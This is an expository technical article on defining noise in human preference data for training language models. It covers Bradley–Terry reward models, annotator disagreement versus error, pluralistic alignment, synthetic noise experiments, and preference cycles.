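# Defining noise in human preference data when people's preferences differ and no single true reward exists

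## Pairwise labels and the Bradley–Terry reward model

Developers train AI language models partly on human choices between pairs of responses. A preference label is the recorded choice of one person, called an annotator, between two responses to the same prompt. Annotators often disagree, and researchers commonly call some of the disagreement noise. In the broadest sense, preference noise is the part of the labels that should not count as evidence of what people prefer. Definitions differ on which part that is, and the usual one assumes that a single true preference underlies everyone's choices.

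*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of a user who asks whether their city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose a language model produces two responses to this question. Response A recommends more car-free streets, with exemptions for some vehicles, and response B recommends keeping current car access. Of ten annotators who compare the responses, seven choose A and three choose B. Should the three labels for B count as noise?

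One of the three annotators may have misread response A. Another may find the responses about equally good and would choose A if asked again tomorrow. The last may have limited mobility, depend on a car, and choose B every time. The first label is a mistake, the second is an unstable answer, and the third reflects a stable difference between people, which researchers call heterogeneity. All three are recorded the same way. A developer who discounts every minority label loses the third annotator's real preference, but keeping them all at full weight means training the model on the first annotator's mistake. A definition of preference noise has to say which of these labels to discount and why, when there may be no correct answer to check them against.

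### How developers collect the labels

The standard way to train on such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, which gives each response a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores. By late 2026, RLHF was only one component of training. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics, developers can reward correct answers directly. They use preference labels mainly for qualities such as style, which are hard to put into a rule. AI models can also supply these labels, but according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human labels as a competitive advantage.

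An annotator usually sees a prompt with two responses and marks a point on a scale. On a five-point scale, the ends mean that one response is "much better" and the middle means a tie. Some early projects used eight points, which leaves no middle and forces a choice. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary label before they train the reward model, so an annotator who slightly prefers B and one who finds A unacceptable produce the same label.

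*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, who had to infer what the user wanted and skip prompts whose task was very unclear. To save time, they ranked between four and nine responses at once, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Any two annotators agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high. If every pair were equally contested, that rate would imply a split of about 84 to 16. A seven-to-three pair is therefore more contested than the average one in that project, though not unusually so. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators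 and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

### The formula and how developers fit it

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. They nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 estimated the "playing strengths" of competitors, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each response has a latent reward r, a hidden number that generates people's choices. The probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b is

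P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two rewards. Solving for the gap gives r(a) − r(b) = ln(P / (1 − P)). A 70% preference for A corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero, 90% gives about 2.2, and 99% about 4.6. Adding 100 to every reward changes no probability, because the probabilities depend only on the gaps.

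Gaps between scores also add up, so the model predicts some preferences from others. If 70% prefer A to B, and 70% prefer B to a third response C, the gap between A and C must be about 1.69, so 84% should prefer A to C. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and nine free numbers determine the probabilities for all of them. This makes the model useful when data is sparse, but it also restricts which preferences the model can represent. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

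The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number. During training, the penalty for each label is −ln P, where P is the probability that the model's current scores give to the annotator's choice. For the ten labels on car-free streets, the total penalty is −7 ln P(A over B) − 3 ln(1 − P(A over B)). It is smallest when P(A over B) equals 0.7, which corresponds to the score gap of 0.85. If all ten annotators had chosen A, the penalty would keep falling toward zero as the gap grew, so no finite gap would minimise it.

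Developers seldom have ten labels for one pair, however. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 labels. They contrast this with a public arena for ranking chatbots, which collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. A developer who collects one label on the car-free question has a 70% chance of recording A and a 30% chance of recording B, and can't see that split from a single label. The reward model has to estimate the size of the gap between A and B from labels on similar pairs.

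### From scores to a trained language model

In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Too much of this training exploits flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model drifts from its original version. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the objective as the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. β sets the strength of the penalty.

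The language model that optimizes this objective gives each response its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose A and B were equally likely before training. With β = 1, the trained model produces A 7/3 times as often as B, the same ratio as among the annotators. With β = 0.1, the ratio becomes (7/3) to the tenth power, or about 4,800 to 1. So even a reward model that fits the 70% preference exactly can produce a language model that almost never gives the minority's answer.

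Direct preference optimisation rearranges this solution to express a response's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original one, plus a term that is the same for both responses. Developers put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the shared term cancels, and fit the language model directly to the labels without a separate reward model. The method still assumes that people choose between responses as the Bradley–Terry model describes.

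### Where the randomness comes from

Random utility is the usual explanation for the element of chance in the Bradley–Terry formula. In this account, each response has a fixed value, and each judgement adds an independent error to it. An annotator chooses A over B when r(A) + e(A) exceeds r(B) + e(B), that is, when e(B) − e(A) is smaller than r(A) − r(B). If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the probability of choosing A is exactly the one the formula gives. Normally distributed errors give an older model with a slightly different curve.

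The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that older model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He considered an observer who compares specimens of handwriting and reacts to each through what he called a "discriminal process". When one specimen seems better, the two reactions differ, "at least on this occasion". The observer may react differently to the same specimen next time, and the specimen's value on the scale is the average reaction over occasions.

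Thurstone saw that the spread of the reactions matters as much as the average. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, from the same year, gives an example with three specimens in which the spread grows by half from each specimen to the next. The second beats the first in 71% of judgements and the third beats the second equally often, but the distance between the second and third is 1.5 times the distance between the first and second. The same percentage can come from a small difference with little noise or a larger difference with more noise. The Bradley–Terry model rules this out by assuming that every comparison has the same spread of error. The gap of 0.85 on car-free streets is therefore measured in units of assumed noise, and if annotators judge some topics more erratically than others, equal gaps will not mean equal differences in value.

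The randomness in these choice models can come from one person's inconsistency or from differences between people. A year later Thurstone, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, wrote that the law ideally applies to a single observer who makes several hundred judgements of every pair. In that setting the error is instability within one person. Later theorists kept the mathematics but changed what it described. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived choice probabilities of the same form from the axiom that the relative chance of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer. The economist Daniel McFadden drew on both Thurstone and Luce. In McFadden's account for Access Magazine, the probabilities come from a distribution of tastes in the population. People with different tastes switch at different points as the costs and other attributes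 of the options change. No one has to make a mistake or waver, because the "error" is what the economist has not observed about each person.

For language-model labels, Sun and colleagues give an interpretation closer to McFadden's than to Thurstone's. They assume that each response has one fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and always picks the response with the higher total, so the only randomness comes from which annotator the developer draws from the population. To derive the Bradley–Terry formula, they must also assume that the differences in bias are independent and follow the same logistic distribution for all prompts, responses and annotators.

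That independence is a strong assumption. The annotator who depends on a car will probably lean the same way on parking charges, bus lanes and road closures, but the model assumes that this person's bias on one question can't help predict their bias on the next. It therefore allows people to differ on a particular pair but can't represent consistent differences across pairs, which would distinguish a stable preference from a passing error.

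The Bradley–Terry model therefore includes a theory of noise, though much of machine learning uses "noise" more narrowly, for a label flipped away from the true order. Given a gap of 0.85, the model predicts that about three annotators in ten will choose B, so the three labels for B are expected, and their number determines the size of the gap. Under this theory, the three labels mean that A is only moderately better than B on a scale that everyone shares. They could equally mean that A is much better for seven people and much worse for three, because the formula fits the 70% in both cases.

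### Pluralistic alignment

Whether that second reading matters depends on what the language model is for. Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) argues that methods such as RLHF fit models to an average preference and so treat human variation "as noise instead of signal". It defines three ways a model can be pluralistic.

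An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Asked about car-free streets, such a model might set out the cases for broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and keeping the current access. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a specified viewpoint, such as one that prioritizes access for people with limited mobility. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers in the same proportions.

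Each aim has its own difficulty. Somebody must decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance. Steering a model towards a group can reduce the group to a stereotype. Matching a population's opinions means repeating the harmful ones as often as people hold them.

Wu and Bodhwani add that calling a model pluralistic means little unless one specifies whose preferences it should match. They imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer some option. A model that reverses these two figures still matches the overall rate of 50% exactly, but it misrepresents both groups.

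The three labels for B matter in different ways for these aims. For an Overton-pluralistic model, one sincere label may be enough to suggest that the view belongs in the answer, though a survey would have to establish how much support it has. Steering requires information about the people who chose B, which is not in the labels alone. Distributional pluralism depends on the count. If one of the three annotators misread response A and would otherwise have chosen it, the right share for B among the ten is 20%, and a model that reproduces the 30% share also reproduces that annotator's mistake. Pluralistic alignment therefore still needs a definition of noise that does not assume the majority is right.

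## Noise defined as departure from a true reward

The usual definition of preference noise assumes that each response has a true reward, written r* and often called the gold reward. A label is noisy if the annotator picked the response with the lower r*, regardless of what the majority picked. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gives a typical version, in which r* measures the quality of a response on some desired aspect, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and noisy labels "disagree with the preference directions induced by the gold reward model".

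If r* ranks A above B on the car-free question, all three labels for B are noise, including the considered choice of the annotator who depends on a car. If r* ranks B above A, the seven labels for A are noise and the flip rate is 70%. Counting the majority as wrong is useful when the question has a correct answer. For example, if two responses solve an equation and most annotators miss a sign error in one of them, the few who notice it give the correct label. On the car-free question, it is much less clear what fact "r*(A) is higher" would state, or for whom it would be true.

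The definition also fits poorly with the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers often use alongside it. Under the gold-reward definition, the three labels for B are errors, but developers need them to estimate the reward gap. A clean dataset would hold ten labels for A, and developers could not tell from those whether A was slightly or vastly better.

Assuming r* is still useful to theorists because it gives them something to prove convergence to. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, judge a reward model by its regret, which is the average r* lost by picking the response the model scores highest instead of the one with the highest r*. Their upper bound on regret is proportional to the squared error of the learned reward, raised to a power. The power is 1/3 in general and approaches 1 as people's preference for the best response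 becomes clearer. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 when the power is 1/3 and 0.001 when it is 1. The guarantee is weaker for pairs people disagree about, so Luo and colleagues equate clear preferences with high-quality data.

According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), this view assumes that each annotator has a preference about the responses, that the task captures it, and that aggregation "recovers the true signal" when annotators disagree. Without rejecting the view outright, the paper argues that labels reflect stable preferences to varying degrees, and that researchers can't yet tell how much a given label does.

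### Three ways to generate noisy labels

Nobody can observe r* for real responses, so researchers who study noise build an artificial r* and corrupt the labels it implies. Gao and colleagues used three noise generators. The gap in r* between the better and worse response is denoted g.

The random generator flips the correct label with a fixed probability n, regardless of the responses. The stochastic generator draws each choice from the logistic formula, with the gap in r* divided by a temperature γ. It almost always picks the better response when the temperature is near zero, and picks either response with nearly equal probability when the temperature is very high. The Gaussian generator adds a normally distributed error, with standard deviation δ, to the r* of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between two such errors has variance 2δ², so this is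 Thurstone's model with r* in place of the average reaction.

| Generator | Chance of choosing the better response | Flipped labels at g = 0.85 | Flipped labels at g = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, n = 20% | 1 − n | 20% | 20% |
| Stochastic, γ = 1 | 1 / (1 + exp(−g/γ)) | 30% | 1% |
| Gaussian, δ = 1 | Φ(g / (δ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution | 27% | under 0.1% |

At γ = 1 the stochastic generator is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Gao and colleagues set γ to 0.9 to get 20% noise on one of their two tasks and to 1.06 to get 30% on the other. So if their gold scores are taken at face value, annotators who behave just as the Bradley–Terry model assumes would count as more than 20% noisy on the first task and nearly 30% noisy on the second.

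Random flips are meant to imitate slips, the temperature is meant to imitate the unpredictability of human choice, and the Gaussian error is meant to imitate a reward model that approximates people's preferences imperfectly. None of the three generators can represent the annotator who depends on a car, because they draw a new error for each label.

A synthetic experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026) suggests a way to represent such a person. Its r* is a weighted sum of 20 features, and its simulated human labels come from r* plus a Gaussian error. It also simulates an AI judge with somewhat different weights, so the judge's labels depart from r* in a consistent direction. The paper treats that departure as bias, with a parameter for its strength. The same formula would describe a human with different priorities, and whether to call the difference bias depends on whose weights one declares to be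 true.

### Results on summaries and dialogue

The experiment that Gao and colleagues ran with these generators is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small. For the gold reward, they trained T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on human preference labels, once for summaries of Reddit posts and once for dialogues with a helpful assistant. A 770-million-parameter T5 model then wrote eight responses to each prompt, and they grouped these into four pairs. A generator labelled the pairs at a chosen noise rate between 5% and 50%, and they trained the smaller model on the labels with direct preference optimisation. The win rate was the share of new prompts on which the gold model scored the trained model's response above its response from before this training.

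Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. At equal noise rates, the type of noise made no significant difference.

Arithmetic explains much of this shape. When a fraction p of the labels is flipped, correct labels outnumber flipped ones by 1 − 2p of the total. That surplus is 80% at a flip rate of 10%, 60% at 20%, 20% at 40%, and zero at 50%. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% therefore removes a quarter of the surplus, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all that remains.

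In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found a similar tolerance in reward models without assuming any r*. They randomly swapped labels in four public datasets. With 30% swapped, reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, and random swaps distort the gap between the scores long before they change the order. If 70% of people prefer A and 30% of the labels are swapped, 58% of the labels still favour A, but the gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.32.

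Gao and colleagues also tried to reduce the harm caused by noise. Stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, generally failed. Filtering worked better. They used the logistic function to convert gold rewards into probabilities of winning, and kept a pair only if one response's probability reached a set threshold. A threshold of 0.8 discarded more than half the pairs and still improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise at every noise rate. As the table above shows, these types of noise mostly flip pairs with similar gold rewards, so the filter removes mislabelled pairs. Random flips are equally likely for all pairs, so filtering left the noise rate unchanged and did not help.

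The filter needs r*, which no developer has, though one could substitute an estimate. It also removes any pair with a gap below about 1.39, including the one on car-free streets. Removing these pairs did little harm in the experiment, because the same gold model supplied the correct labels and graded the outcome, and it scored the two responses in a close pair almost equally. Real annotators, however, may hold firm and opposite views on a close pair.

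### Noise rates for real labels

Gao and colleagues motivate their study with the estimate that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy. Here "ground truth" means a reference such as the judgement of domain experts, no longer a gold reward model. The rates they collect from earlier work run from 19% to 37% for human annotators, from 15% to about 41% for AI judges, and from 21% to 37% for reward models. Nobody had access to r*, so each figure is the rate at which one set of labels failed to match another.

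The human figure comes from the paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Two human judges agreed on 81% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included, so they disagreed on 19% and 37%. The "noise" here is therefore how often two people disagree, and it nearly doubles when ties are included. AI judges on the same benchmark have a lower rate, 15% to 34%, because they matched a human slightly more often than a second human did.

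For AI judges and reward models, the reference is a set of human labels. Reward models for Reddit summaries disagreed with those labels on 21% to 27% of pairs. The gold reward model in the experiment on summaries is the same kind of model, trained on similar data. Its scores served as the true reward in that experiment, even though similar models appear as a source of noise in the list of noise rates.

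If 70% of a population prefers A and 30% prefers B, the noise rate depends on the reference. It is 30% measured against the majority, 42% against a second person drawn at random, and 70% against a panel of transport experts who prefer B. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which implies about 27% noise measured against a second annotator, or about 16% against the majority if all pairs were equally contested.

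A developer can also select annotators for their agreement with the reference. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting labellers was agreement with OpenAI's own researchers. Labellers chosen this way will look less noisy when measured against the researchers' judgement, partly because people who judged differently were less likely to be hired. Disagreement with experts can still be a fair measure of error when the experts are checking facts. But a mismatch rate means little unless the reader knows who supplied the reference judgements and what question they were answering.

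### Simulated annotators in robotics

Robotics researchers use the same definition with a longer list of faults. Their annotators compare short clips of a robot's behaviour, and r* is the reward function that programmers wrote for the task, added up over the clip. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a simulated annotator to stand in for people, partly because nobody has access to a real person's reward function. It processes each pair of clips in four steps:

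1. If both clips earn less than a set amount, it skips the pair.
2. If the two totals are nearly equal, it records a tie.
3. Otherwise it chooses with the logistic formula. A discount can give the end of the clip more weight than the beginning, which simulates short-sightedness.
4. It reverses the choice with a fixed probability, which simulates a mistake.

Lee and colleagues tested one fault at a time. The mistaken annotator reversed 10% of its choices. The short-sighted annotator multiplied the weight by 0.9 for each step back in time, so an event 22 steps before the end counted about a tenth as much as the final moment. The learning algorithms often did badly with mistakes and with random choices from the logistic formula, but skips and ties did no comparable harm. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, skips and ties were even more useful than a perfect annotator who always picked a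 winner. Declining to rank two similar clips may depart from the order of r*, but it does not damage the data as a reversed label does.

Short-sightedness fits oddly in this list because it may not be an error. With no randomness added, the short-sighted annotator gives the same answer to the same pair every time, and contradicts r* only because it weighs the parts of the clip differently. The same labels could come from someone who has forgotten how the clip began, which is a fault, or from someone who thinks a robot's final position matters most.

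Researchers were still using B-Pref noise in 2026, sometimes with a separate reward for each person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates users who put different weights on three features of a robot's behaviour. It then alters 16% or 28% of their labels so that they "more closely resemble real humans". Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, also give each simulated user a separate utility, such as a preferred running speed. With twelve users, B-Pref noise cut the average satisfaction their method achieved from 0.51 to 0.39 on one task and made little difference on the other three. In these designs, a user who likes slow robots does not count as noisy for disagreeing with one who likes fast robots. The experimenters can separate noise from disagreement cleanly because they wrote every utility themselves.

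In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared simulated labels with those of a human crowd on standing, walking and running tasks. The simulated labels were a good proxy for human labels in some circumstances, and robots trained on the two sets could perform similarly even when the labels did not agree strongly. Training only on examples with high agreement between annotators brought no meaningful improvement. If most of the disagreement had been error, removing it should have helped, unless the loss of data cancelled the gain.

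### Labels that contradict the reward more than half the time

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, report a case that fits this definition poorly. They used human labels for a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen to a target position. The labels contradicted the task's "ground-truth" reward 60% of the time for clips of human demonstrations and 55% of the time for clips from a program trained to imitate such demonstrations. Yang and colleagues call the annotations "exceptionally noisy" and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method's performance in this task.

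Carelessness alone can't be expected to produce such a rate, because an annotator who ignores the clips and tosses a coin will contradict the reward half the time on average. The stochastic and Gaussian generators also approach 50% as their noise grows but never exceed it. An expected rate above 50% requires choices that systematically contradict the reward.

However, luck could explain this result. With only 100 labelled pairs, coin tosses would typically land within about ten points of 50%, so 55% is unremarkable. Coin tosses would give 60% or more about 3% of the time. Yang and colleagues also do not say how they counted ties. If a tie counts as a contradiction whenever the two rewards differ, the rate can exceed 50% even if nobody systematically preferred the lower-reward clip.

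The annotators may also have judged by a criterion other than the programmed reward. Yang and colleagues credit the pen labels to Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), whose paper, *Preference Transformer*, describes how they labelled clips of other simulated robots. They were robotics specialists and expected their labels to be "high-quality and clean". They were instructed to mark down a robot that fell or moved abnormally, even if it had got further than the other one. In one pair, the programmed reward favoured an ant-like robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped over, and the human chose the other clip. Kim and colleagues found high disagreement between people and the programmed reward on all their tasks and attributed it to the reward missing such events, whereas Yang and colleagues attributed the same kind of mismatch to the labels.

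Something similar could have happened with the pen. An annotator might care whether the hand has a secure grip, while the reward measures how close the pen is to its target. Such labels could contradict the reward more than half the time even if every choice was careful. This is conjecture, since the published instructions cover other robots. Annotators may also have used different criteria from one another. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that crowd labels on related control tasks may mix several distinct preferences, which its algorithms struggle to capture.

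Results from training on the labels give some support to a different criterion. If 60% of the labels were reversed at random, most would be wrong, and training on them should steer the hand away from behavior that earns reward. Yet the method of Yang and colleagues scored 70 and 89 on the two pen datasets, measured by that same reward. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports scores of 76 and 75 from preference labels, against 42 to 54 for two standard methods that learned from the ground-truth reward.

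These scores are weaker evidence than they look because the clips come from demonstrations of the task or imitations of them, and methods that learn from a fixed set of good examples can do well even with a wrong reward. Yang and colleagues ran their main tests on other data to avoid this problem. A third method, using the same labels, scored only 4.5 and 14.4. Showing the same pairs to the same annotators again would be a more direct test. Annotators who answered at random would change about half their answers, whereas those with a settled criterion would mostly contradict the reward on the same pairs as before.

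## Why preferences with several dimensions do not fit the Bradley–Terry model

Annotators who compare responses weigh several things at once, such as accuracy, warmth and brevity. The Bradley–Terry model can represent their preferences if everyone trades these dimensions off in the same way. Suppose every annotator values one point of accuracy as much as two points of warmth. Each response then has a single latent reward, equal to twice its accuracy rating plus its warmth rating. A response rated 3 for accuracy and 1 for warmth scores 7, and so does one rated 2 and 3, so annotators should split evenly between them. Any shared rule that turns the ratings into one number would work, not only a weighted sum.

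The weights can also change from prompt to prompt. A reward model scores a response together with its prompt, so it can learn that people want accuracy in tax advice and warmth in a condolence letter. The Bradley–Terry model can fail to fit when the weights depend on something the reward model does not receive, such as the annotator's identity, or when people do not trade the dimensions off against each other at all.

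### Pooling two groups

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. These differences add up, so for any three responses a, b and c, the log-odds of preferring a to c must equal the log-odds of preferring a to b plus the log-odds of preferring b to c, whatever the rewards.

The next example combines two groups of equal size, each of which follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The first group's rewards for a, b and c are 4, 2 and 0, and the second group's are 0, 2 and 0. The groups differ only in their reward for a, which might be a thorough but cold answer. The pooled share for each pair is the average of the two groups' shares.

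| Pair | First group | Second group | Pooled | Best fit with a single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 88% | 12% | 50% | 45% |
| b over c | 88% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| a over c | 98% | 50% | 74% | 79% |

The pooled log-odds are 0 for a over b and 2 for b over c. They add up to 2, so the model requires 88% for a over c, but the actual share is 74%. The share falls short because the logistic curve flattens near 100%. Compared with b's 88% against c, a's share is only ten points higher in the group that likes a, but 38 points lower in the group that dislikes it.

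The pooled annotators split evenly between a and b, so any model that gives each option a single score must score a and b equally and predict that the same share of annotators prefers each to c. The actual shares are 74% for a and 88% for b. Replacing the logistic curve with a different one would not fix this mismatch.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that when a single Bradley–Terry model is used for a population of groups with different preferences, it has an error that a richer reward function can't remove. Their lower bound on this error grows as the groups' choice probabilities differ more. Part of the error comes from not knowing who the annotator is. With only two responses, a single reward can exactly reproduce the share of the whole population that prefers each one, but it can't predict how a particular annotator will choose. With three or more responses, it can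 get the population's shares wrong as well.

### Tests on real choices

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether log-odds add up in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. For each pair of models, they compared the log-odds in direct votes with those implied by the pair's results against shared opponents. Among unrelated models, the two matched closely on average, with a slope of 0.99 where the Bradley–Terry model requires 1.

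The Bradley–Terry model failed for related models, whose matchups were more one-sided than their scores implied. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted, which turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%.

The classical explanation is that people compare similar options on the few details in which they differ. Suppose response A is about car-free streets, and a copy of it differs only in getting one street name wrong. Almost everyone who notices will prefer the original, but the two may do equally well against response B, where the choice depends on transport policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those equal results would imply that people split evenly between A and its copy. In Thurstone's terms, the errors in judging A and its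 copy are strongly correlated, so the difference between them varies less.

That explanation doesn't depend on people disagreeing, but disagreement could produce the same pattern. If voters differ in how much they like some trait that related models share, contests between those models will also be unusually decisive. Bakshi and colleagues say Arena votes can't distinguish between the two explanations. The votes are also only indirect evidence about reward models, because they rank models across many prompts, whereas a reward model ranks responses to one prompt.

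*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If at least half of the choices favour a over b, and at least half favour b over c, then the share favouring a over c must be at least the larger of those two shares. Any single score with independent, identically distributed errors meets this condition, but the two pooled groups break it, because 74% is less than 88%.

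They applied the test to the choices of seven language models in four tasks, such as picking the funnier of two jokes or deciding whom a runaway car should hit. In nearly every case, the violations were too large to be explained by sampling error around a single score. A mixture of several Bradley–Terry rankings usually predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking. The same method split human answers to the car dilemmas into three rankings. The first accounted for 59% of comparisons and gave priority to saving children and pregnant women. The second accounted for 26% and gave priority to law-abiding and high-status people. The third accounted for the remaining 15% and fitted neither description.

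Repeated factual errors can make a single-score model fail in the same way as differences in values, so each ranking does not necessarily represent a set of values. When the models compared the populations of US cities, four of the seven also needed more than one ranking. One of them placed Denver, the 19th-largest city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to "structured confusion" about particular cities.

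### Majorities that form a cycle

In the pooled example the single reward gets the shares wrong, but c still comes last for everyone who compares the totals. Sometimes no order is right. Take three other responses with these ratings:

| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose three annotators rank responses a, b and c. The one who cares only about accuracy ranks them a, b, c, the one who cares only about warmth ranks them b, c, a, and the one who cares only about brevity ranks them c, a, b. Each annotator is consistent, but two of them prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, which is a Condorcet cycle. Given the first two majorities, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 80% of annotators prefer a to c, but only 33% do. The model fits these preferences best when it gives all three responses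 the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

One person can produce the same cycle by choosing whichever response wins on more dimensions. The mathematician Kenneth May described individual cycles of this kind in 1954. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky studied cycles that arise when people overlook small differences on one dimension until the differences add up to a large one. Raheja and Pochhi's general explanation, that different attributes dominate different comparisons, covers both. A person who added the three scores with equal weight would give every response a total of 6 and have no preference. Someone who counts wins has a firm preference on every pair and will repeat it when asked again, so the cycle does not come from unstable answers, though it may reflect a conflict between that person's criteria.

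*Beyond Arrow* (2026) counts wins in this way with real measurements of language models, such as accuracy, running time and length of output. Each measure counts as a vote for the model that does better on it. Taking three of the six measures at a time, the paper finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A high count is easy to reach, because six measures form 20 trios and a subject counts as cyclic if any of them produces a cycle among any three models.

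### When a reward can respect every majority

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025; accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*) places a weaker condition on the reward than the Bradley–Terry model does. It defines a reward as capturing a population's preferences if the response that a majority prefers always has the higher reward, regardless of the size of the gap.

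They prove that if no pair is exactly tied, such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. With a cycle, r(a) would have to exceed r(b), r(b) exceed r(c), and r(c) exceed r(a), which is impossible. Without one, the majorities put all the responses in a single order, and any numbers that decrease along that order can serve as rewards. It is enough to check for cycles of three, because every longer cycle contains three responses that form a cycle themselves.

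When Liu and colleagues divided a population at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, with every division equally likely, about 6% of the divisions gave a cycle. They also prove that, with at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude that rewards will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences.

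That conclusion depends on how the annotators' rankings arise. In one version of the theorem, each annotator picks a ranking uniformly at random, regardless of the responses' quality. Chance alone can then produce cycles. With three annotators and three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings are cyclic, which is again about 6%.

The other version, which looks more realistic, uses a model named after Luce. Each response has a positive weight λ. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. In a large population of such annotators, the share who prefer response i to response j is λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with ln λ as the reward. A single reward therefore describes the population's pairwise preferences perfectly, and those preferences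 contain no cycles.

The cycles in this version come from the small number of annotators. If two-thirds of a population prefer one response to another, a panel of three will vote the other way 26% of the time, while a panel of 101 will hardly ever do so. In the theorem, the panel stays fixed and the weights stay within fixed limits while the number of responses grows, so more and more responses have nearly equal weights, and the panel's majority preferences are bound to form a cycle among some of them. Such a cycle is real for a developer who wants to serve exactly those annotators, but it is sampling error for one who treats them as a sample of the public.

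A single cycle may also be harmless. Ten responses contain 120 trios, and a cycle among three bad responses makes no difference to a developer who wants the best one. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. They prove that such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, but their proof relies on the same assumptions about small panels.

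### Measured cycle rates

Researchers can rarely measure how common cycles are from ordinary preference datasets for language models. Finding a cycle among three responses requires comparing all three pairs, but each response typically appears in only one comparison.

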